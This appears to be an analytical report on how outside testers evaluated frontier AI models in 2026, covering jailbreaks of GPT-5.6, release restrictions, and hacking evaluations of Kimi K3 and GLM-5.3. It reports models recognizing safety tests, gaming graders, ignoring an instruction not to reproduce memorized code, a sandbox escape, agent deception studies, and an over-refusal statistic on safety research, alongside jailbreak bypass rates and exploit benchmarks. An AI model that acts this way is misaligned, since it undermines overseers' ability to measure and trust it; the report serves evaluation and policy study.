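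OpenAI responded to each jailbreak, but it went ahead with the launch even though UK AISI had also found that skilled testers could break these safeguards in hours, and evidently thought this was still true at launch. OpenAI points out that the testers had help that real attackers lack, including live feedback on how the filters had classified each attempt. It also argues that severe harm requires several successful steps, with safeguards along the way. Finally, it argues that broad access helps defenders, because its tests found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. These arguments are reasonable, but UK AISI could not have stopped the launch if it disagreed with them.

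GPT-5.6 also provides some of the best evidence that outsiders find flaws a developer misses. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded in 10 percent of tests early in the campaign and in none after OpenAI had added protections. UK AISI still found other universal jailbreaks within hours. The comparison is rough because the two efforts used different methods and may have overlapped in time, but it suggests that an outsider can raise the chance of finding a flaw (D in the formula above) even when the developer has searched hard.

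Nearly all the repairs to OpenAI's products were to filters, monitors and settings on its own servers, which would not come with published weights. Claude Opus 4 is the exception, because Anthropic changed the model's training. The most common benefit of early testing in the United States is therefore worth much less to a company that plans to publish weights. The American cases provide little evidence of how often a tester can get a developer to retrain a model or hold it back.

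Findings can also improve a later model. In an earlier audit, UK AISI noticed that Claude models refused to help with some legitimate safety research. Anthropic then used an evaluation aimed at this kind of refusal. In UK AISI's tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 26 percent of safety research tasks, compared with 62 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not credit the audit with this improvement, but a tester without early access could contribute in the same way.

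### Limits set by companies and the government

Some of the best-known release restrictions of 2026 had causes other than early outside testing. The Information reported that in April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected partners. This appears to have been the company's own choice. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a June request as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. If that is right, it had not asked Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April. Outside tests may have informed Anthropic's decision, but no tester had the power to impose it.

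The June 12 order was direct government pressure. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Fortune (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

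The government worried that a possible jailbreak would let users get Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Cybersecurity News (2026) traces the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The company said Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day.

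If the account of the Amazon executives and NSA reviewers is accurate, people outside Anthropic reported a flaw after launch, and within weeks the company had withdrawn two products and strengthened them. No early test described here had such a large effect on a release. But the outcome also depended on the government's legal power over an American company and on Anthropic's ability to switch off the servers running the models. Neither condition would hold for a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. A forced withdrawal may also be unjustified, and Anthropic may well have been right that the problem was narrow.

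Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, citing security concerns. The first group had about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives told reporters the company simply sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, and that they could not share how the approvals worked.

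CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this and said that no such permission was required or granted, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly two days later, after a staggered rollout that it had said it did not prefer.

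CAISI's testing may have affected the launch date, or officials may have wanted time to finish their new testing framework. The source described the testing but not its results, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed. The request came before CAISI's additional testing, so no finding from that testing can have prompted it.

### Short windows and no duty to act

UK AISI spent three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research. Apollo received one version of the model on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. GPT-5.6's private testers had more than 20 working days before the broad launch, including about two weeks after the government asked OpenAI to limit the release. That request probably gave them extra time in which their findings could still affect the broad launch.

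More time does not oblige a developer to act on test results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

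Companies may act more responsibly than their policies require, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice. California's SB 53 also gives the policies some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A policy that says a company "may consider" a pause would be hard to violate. The fine is also small for a company that expects to earn billions from a new model.

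### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo, an outside tester, found no extreme misbehavior in its preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's output often included remarks about being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long, and gave no formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's safety.

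UK AISI measured the problem in three Claude models by counting how often each mentioned a test unprompted, then asking each directly whether it was looking at a test or a real conversation.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognizes a single test conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

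A model that guessed would be right half the time on the second measure. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognizing tests but the least likely to mention them. Testers who count only these mentions could therefore conclude that the problem is shrinking when it is growing.

Chinese models are also learning to recognize safety tests. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety testing lab in Singapore, published results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It used a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in fictional scenarios that threaten its goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near the American level in a few months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent, according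 to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at nearly 80 percent.

The Next Web treats these scores as the share of cases where a model recognized the test and changed its behavior. The announcement for *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, a talk by Neo Research's founder, describes the 60 percent only as the share of tests in which Kimi K2.6 showed awareness. The second reading is safer because a model can notice a test without changing its behavior. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not to greater honesty. If they relied on the models' written reasoning, the figure could also be too low, for the reason UK AISI's results suggest.

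Scores also depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 percent on Neo Research's test but mentioned a test in only 11 percent of UK AISI's interactions. The biotechnology company LatchBio found that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, referred to the evaluation setup in about 61 percent of its runs, compared with 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes the model as spending much of its effort guessing what the grader would reward, even when there was no grader. This is closer to gaming an exam than to hiding dangerous intentions, but it can also distort test results.

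A model's ability to recognize tests affects early and late testing alike, but late testers may have an advantage if the weights are public. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Hua and colleagues in which changing a model's internal activity reduced this recognition and made its answers more like those in ordinary use. Anyone with the weights can try this without the developer's consent, but a tester who can only send questions through an interface can't. With a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, CAISI might therefore learn more about what the model will do when it thinks nobody is checking than Apollo could learn about Opus 4.6 in a few days.

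### Effects that never become public

Developers publish system cards for models they release. A company that shelved a model because of a tester's warning would have no reason to publish a card and several commercial reasons to keep the decision private. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that this has never happened.

Some effects of early testing would be invisible even inside the company. Developers who know UK AISI will attack their filters next month have a reason to strengthen them now, and nobody would record that improvement as an outside finding. Other results stay private for good reasons. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-5.6's safeguards, for example, leaves out details that could help attackers.

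Published accounts can also make outside testing look more effective than it is. Companies choose which collaborations to write about, and they have more reason to describe a flaw fixed in one day than a warning that nobody followed up. When staff and outsiders find the same problem, as with Claude Opus 4, even an honest account may not make clear who deserves the credit.

Developers could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing when a tester reported each finding, whether their own staff already knew about it, and what they then changed. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Agent is more detailed than most, but readers still have to infer whether CAISI found the flaws before or after launch.

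## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: tests around the release of weights

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies each offered a new model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27, 11 days later. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and released the weights 14 days later, on August 28. In each interval, a foreign tester could still have given the developer a reason to delay the release or retrain the model.

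The American and British institutes published findings about K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, apparently without affecting the release. Z.ai itself chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and the first known assessment by a foreign institute came out almost three weeks after the weights did.

### Kimi K3: a preliminary result within a week

The joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) came out on Thursday, July 23. Moonshot's deadline was the following Monday, so the company had one full working day to react.

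The main test was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. The model receives 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and must try to turn each one into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose and take over the target.

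K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model at hacking in June. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones." The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 probably did less than half the work in a typical attempt.

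K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models managed 6 and 7. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a low rate matters, because an attacker can try again. At a 10 percent success rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed attempts might alert someone, but the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

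K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, but the public versions have them on. For an ordinary user who wants help with an attack, K3's disadvantage is therefore smaller than it was in the tests.

The institutes ran only a selective set of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup," which they do not explain. A developer that hosts a model can cap usage and change the model between runs. Each test also passes through the developer's servers, so an institute that sends private tasks to a company in a rival bloc shows that company what the institute is testing for. The tasks could also end up in the next model's training data.

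The institutes had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. That estimate is less certain than their estimates for the other models, which drew on more tasks from more areas of hacking. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once the weights were public.

The quick ExploitBench score may still be accurate. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card for its own model, gives K3 a score of 32.2 percent. But the card does not make clear who ran that test, and Z.ai could have taken the figure from someone else.

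### Moonshot's response

Moonshot probably released the weights on schedule. Forkast gives the date as July 27, although it may have repeated the planned date. The institutes' page, updated on August 12, still described the release as upcoming. By late August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treated K3 as the leading model with public weights.

The institutes do not mention any contact with Moonshot, any reply from the company or any change to the model, so it is unclear whether they sent Moonshot the findings privately or whether anyone there read them before the release.

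The case is a weak test of whether Moonshot would listen. The main finding, that K3 was well behind the best American models, gave the company little reason to wait. The finding about safeguards was more serious, but one working day is not enough to retrain a model to refuse harmful requests and test it again. Moonshot could have postponed the release, as Z.ai did a few weeks later, but a company about to publish weights may see little point in fixing safeguards that users can remove.

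The July tests also covered only what K3 would do when someone told it to attack. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) links to a report by independent security researchers about K3 escaping a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software safely. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) says that in September Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of the agents had independently escaped its operators' control. Both accounts could be right if the researchers still controlled K3 when it left the sandbox.

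### GLM-5.3: who tested it during the two weeks

All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training on practice tasks. Its hacking skill grew "faster than we expected," according to the model card. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests turning vulnerabilities into attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. On ExploitGym, a similar test, it solved 130 of 869 tasks with six hours for each, up from 39.

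Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai apparently did not expect the model to also become so much better at exploiting them.

Z.ai planned to use the delay to harden the model. According to Yang (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, this meant limiting the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defense. This is difficult because attack and defense rely on much the same skill. A defender often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will prioritize fixing it.

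Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3. Axios describes a tiered program that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. According to Yang, however, all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model from the first day, and wider access through the API was due soon. Z.ai may have kept a less restricted version for its partners. If so, a foreign institute with an ordinary subscription would have been testing a more restricted version than the partners had.

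Z.ai has said that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, but there is no published list of those that tested the model between August 14 and 28. Some likely candidates had worked with Z.ai before the launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names researchers from two Chinese universities, Tsinghua and Nankai, and six Chinese security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

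These partners helped Z.ai find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. This result is weak evidence about the safety of GLM-5.3, because the partners were looking for flaws in other people's software rather than testing how easily criminals could misuse the model. Older models may also have made some of the discoveries, since Axios attributes them to Z.ai's "GLM models" in general.

Other outsiders published results before the weights came out, but these measured general ability. Proximal had scored GLM-5.3 on difficult software projects by launch day. On August 18, according to SemiAnalysis, the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 60 points on its index of general ability. Outsiders could therefore produce useful results within days, at least on tests that did not involve hacking.

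While the large model's weights were still pending, Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under a license with almost no conditions. It also confirmed that Flash was Ox Alpha, an anonymous model already popular on OpenRouter. Flash may be much weaker at hacking than the large model, in which case releasing it early made sense.

### What changed before the weights came out

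The clearest change was the move from GLM-5.2's standard open-source license to a new one for GLM-5.3. ITHome's (IT之家) *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that an organization with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it can offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. That covers a small number of very large companies. Smaller hosts need no review, and criminals would ignore the license.

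It is harder to tell whether the model itself changed. At launch, Z.ai described three layers of protection. One blocked abusive requests at the programming interface, another checked a task's purpose while the model worked on it, and the third was the model's own training to refuse. Securities Times (证券时报), in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, reports that Z.ai said openly that only this training would still work after the weight release. The two weeks could therefore have made downloaded copies safer only if Z.ai used them to change the weights.

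If Z.ai did harden the model, its attack skill seems to have survived. The model card published with the weights lists the same scores as the launch announcement, 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai may have copied the old figures, but CAISI later measured about 61 percent on ExploitBench, and Japan's AI Safety Institute measured 52 percent with only one attempt at each task. If the hardening had removed much of the attack skill, both scores should have been well below 54 percent.

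Refusals could have improved without affecting these scores. Later tests found the refusals weak, but no outsider appears to have published a comparable measurement of the August 14 version. The safety work may therefore have improved refusals somewhat or had no effect on them. A foreign institute could have found out which by testing the hosted model in August and the published weights in September, even without help from Z.ai.

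### The findings after August 28

CAISI published first, on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts at each task.

Anthropic then published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on September 29. Their simulated attackers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders.

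Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it benefits when releasing a free alternative looks reckless. This is a reason to test the bypass rates independently. But Anthropic's results on ability are unflattering to its own product. According to Securities Times, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

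The security research firm Irregular reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a somewhat different assessment.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on October 30. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 tasks, whereas K3 had achieved it on none in July.

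The table below gives the time from each model's release to each tester's first result. For GLM-5.2, the time runs to July 8, when CAISI completed its assessment, rather than July 17, when CAISI published it (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Tester and result | Date in 2026 | Days after hosted launch | Days after weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, full assessment finished | July 8 | 22 | 22 |
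| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, preliminary hacking tests | July 23 | 7 | 4 days before the planned date |
| GLM-5.3 | Artificial Analysis, general ability only | August 18 | 4 | 10 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking ability | September 17 | 34 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, hacking ability and safeguards | September 29 | 46 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, simulated attacks and obedience to rules (date of first press report) | October 29 | 76 | 62 |
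| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, hacking ability | October 30 | 77 | 63 |

CAISI was only slightly faster with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.2, counting from the release of the weights. It could have used the hosted model for two weeks before that release, but it either did not start then or gained little time by doing so. The K3 assessment shows that CAISI and UK AISI can publish a narrow result in a week.

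Such a result can also go out of date within weeks. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might be exaggerated. The later GLM-5.3 results removed most of the support for that argument. On October 2, Japan's institute reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for download for five weeks.

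### What a short test would have missed

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, below the 2.80 the institute had measured for the older GLM-5.2. A tester with a deadline might have published that score and reassured readers about the model.

The institute read through its records instead. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that GLM-5.3 never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. In those tasks, it could have written a working exploit and still received no credit. The records contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 percent of the exchanges.

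The institute then changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test. These settings controlled whether the model was explicitly put in reasoning mode and whether it could see its earlier reasoning. The number of calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and the score rose almost fourteenfold to 8.34. GLM-5.2 improved only from 2.80 to 3.37 under the same settings, so the original setup had hidden most of the newer model's ability but little of the older one's. The institute could not say which of the three changes mattered most.

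A second run takes time. The 41 tasks took more than 74 hours in total, though testers can run them in parallel. Testers also need time to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and decide whether a correction is fair. In this case they had a good clue, because Z.ai had already published a score of 54.4 percent. The first tester of an unreleased model may have nothing to compare a suspiciously low score with.

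Irregular's longer examination raised a different doubt, about whether high scores reflect an ability to find unknown vulnerabilities. It tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities deliberately inserted into open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that can reconstruct the original code can spot an inserted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original.

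In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that four out of five successes were fake. Those tests did not prohibit using remembered code, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. It repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Someone who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes despite the violation.

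ExploitBench may have a similar weakness because its vulnerabilities are public. The Japanese institute warns that GLM-5.3 may have seen the fixes, analyses or even working exploits during training. The test also covered only V8, without the other protections of a real browser. Anthropic went further on both points. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and confirmed a complete attack chain in an isolated environment, according to Securities Times. Memorized answers cannot easily explain that result, although skilled researchers were guiding the model.

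Most of these discoveries depended more on time than on access to the weights. Pogorelec notes that Irregular used the officially released version of the model, but a tester with enough time could also have read transcripts from a hosted model, as long as the developer showed the model's reasoning. The Japanese institute reports its costs as estimated usage fees, about $679 for the 41 tasks, so it may have used a hosted copy.

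But more time does not make up for the lack of an early warning. UK AISI and CAISI needed only a week to see that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Testers can detect weak safeguards quickly, but a low ability score needs much more checking before anyone should rely on it. Foreign testers who have only the interval before weight release would therefore do best to test the safeguards first, while the developer can still try to improve them.

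### Why Z.ai waited

Outside criticism could have influenced the delay, since Z.ai's staff had good reason to read two sets of findings published before the GLM-5.3 launch. CAISI reported in its July 17 assessment, four weeks before the launch, that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. The K3 findings followed six days later.

Zixuan Li of Z.ai gave another explanation, according to ITHome, saying that the company added two weeks of safety evaluation because of GLM-5.3's advanced hacking abilities. Z.ai's own tests had shown the ExploitBench score more than doubling, so it could tell that this release was different without a foreign institute's help. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, whose safeguards CAISI criticized, without such a delay.

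The wait also helped Z.ai's business. For two weeks it could sell subscriptions while nobody else could host the model. It could also present itself as a security company, and a public delay because the model was too good at hacking was effective advertising to security firms. On launch day, Z.ai opened a service that scans code for vulnerabilities. Securities Times reports that by mid-September, 100 security firms had built GLM models into their products or operations, and security had become the first specialized field in which GLM-5.3 earned substantial revenue.

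Politics may also have contributed to the delay. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Z.ai, a Chinese company with customers abroad, had a reason to look careful before any rules were written. It may also have copied American companies, which had begun giving their strongest hacking models to security partners first. If so, Americans influenced the delay through their example or the threat of regulation, rather than through a particular test result.

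Z.ai's response to the flaw that CAISI had identified is better evidence of the reasons for the delay than its stated motives are. If CAISI's criticism had been the main reason, Z.ai would probably have concentrated on making GLM-5.3 refuse exploit work. But the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic got past its safeguards at least 64 percent of the time. The criticism therefore led to no visible fix, though Z.ai may have tried and failed, since it is hard to train a model to refuse attackers without also refusing defenders.

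Later findings have not produced one either, at least in public. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's report, according to AsiaOne. Securities Times covered Anthropic's findings within a day, including the bypass rates, but the only Z.ai comment it quoted was from August. So the findings do reach China quickly, but getting the company to act on them is harder. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects the leading Chinese laboratories to introduce corrective measures. The next GLM model will be better evidence of whether Z.ai has done so than any statement, because outsiders can run the same safeguard tests on it.

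The delay is good evidence that a Chinese developer will hold back weights for safety work when its own test results worry it, but weak evidence that foreign criticism can make it do so. Nobody has yet tested this more directly by giving a developer foreign evaluators' findings before it releases the weights. At the pace of the K3 assessment, CAISI and UK AISI could have had preliminary findings on GLM-5.3 by August 21, a week before the weight release, when the developer had publicly said it was still working on the safeguards.

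## Whether older closed models give enough warning

A government that cannot test a Chinese model early may still have a fair idea of what it will be able to do, because an American model could often do the same things some months earlier. UK AISI calls these months a "preparation time." Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix vulnerable software before anyone can download a model with the same capabilities and no safeguards. That would lower H in the formula above, the harm that testing could still prevent.

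In 2026, older closed models gave fairly good warning of the hacking skill of later open models. GLM-5.3 appeared at about the time UK AISI's figures suggested that an open model might match Claude Mythos Preview. But by then defenders had fixed only a small share of the vulnerabilities they had found in open-source software, and a forecast of a new model's skill is little help in predicting how it will behave.

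### How testers measure the lag

The capability lag is the time between the release of a leading closed model and that of a rival model with similar test results. Testers measure it by giving the rival and earlier closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model with the closest score, and counting the months between the two releases.

UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suit someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest need ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. In July 2026, UK AISI therefore estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between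 January and September 2025.

UK AISI treats the seven-month end of the range as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The true lag could be slightly shorter than estimated, since UK AISI did not tune its setup for the best performance from the open models.

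These figures describe past lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, distinguishes the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match from the time an open model will take to match today's best closed one. Testers can measure only the first, but a government planning its defenses needs to know the second. The two differ whenever closed or open models start to improve faster. UK AISI similarly cautions that its own result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

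### CAISI's combined score

CAISI also estimates a single figure for each model's general ability. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it does this with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty at the same time, so it can compare models that took different tests. A plain average of test scores would mislead, because some tests are much harder than others and not every model has taken every test.

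The version CAISI chose has one number for each model's capability, θ, and one for each task's difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI then presents capability on a points scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are successes per failure, so ten times the odds does not mean ten times the chance. The last column below gives the stronger model's chance of solving a task that the weaker model solves half the time.

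| Lead in points | Odds multiplied by | Stronger model's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | About 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points in April 2026, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

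DeepSeek's account is somewhat more flattering. CAISI notes that V4 Pro looks about as good as American models only two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. But DeepSeek's technical paper puts the model 3 to 6 months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted one scale for overall ability and another for hacking alone.

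| Model | Tester | What the tests cover | Closest earlier closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields, including hacking | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated corporate network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
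| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four fields, including hacking | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The two institutes used different hacking tasks and still matched GLM-5.2 to the same model, which makes the four-month figure more believable than either result would alone.

### The dispute over the eight months

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who cover open models in their newsletter Interconnects, think CAISI's figure rests on too little evidence. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), they trace most of the gap to three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro fell well behind Opus 4.6 on those three: hacking puzzles (32 to 46 percent), translating software into another programming language (44 to 60) and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (46 to 63). It was within a point of Opus 4.6 on a graduate-level science test and ahead of it on one mathematics test,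 97 to 92 percent.

Each of those three tests has a problem. CAISI ran only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the results for the rest. It keeps the translation test private, so outsiders cannot check it, and it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave the models only simple tools and a fixed budget, whereas programmers use them in products such as Claude Code, and developers train their models for such products. They prefer an index from the research group Epoch AI, which shows a gap of 3 to 7 months since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this index also uses item response theory, so the choice of tests and how they are run probably matter more here than the statistical method.

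CAISI does not appear to have answered these critics directly, but it had already addressed some of their points in its evaluation. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It gave all models the same tools and budgets, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test to make sure it was running V4 Pro properly.

CAISI could also have argued, with good reason, that several of the other six tests are nearly useless for measuring a gap, because every leading model now gets almost everything right. If GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both score 96 percent on a mathematics test, their scores don't show which is better at mathematics. Any measured gap then has to come from the few hard tests that remain.

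Private tests may also be the better guide. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because their developers train on public test questions or close imitations of them. Part of the difference could also come from flaws in the testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly, and some closed developers have seen part of the "private" questions. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled.

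CAISI's statistical formula gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human exam data that the standard methods were designed for. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, whereas an exam board may have data from thousands of students.

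By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, without linking either change to the criticism. The fall in the estimated lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, may therefore partly reflect the different tests. The hacking figures are a better guide for anyone preparing for cyberattacks, and the institutes broadly agree on them.

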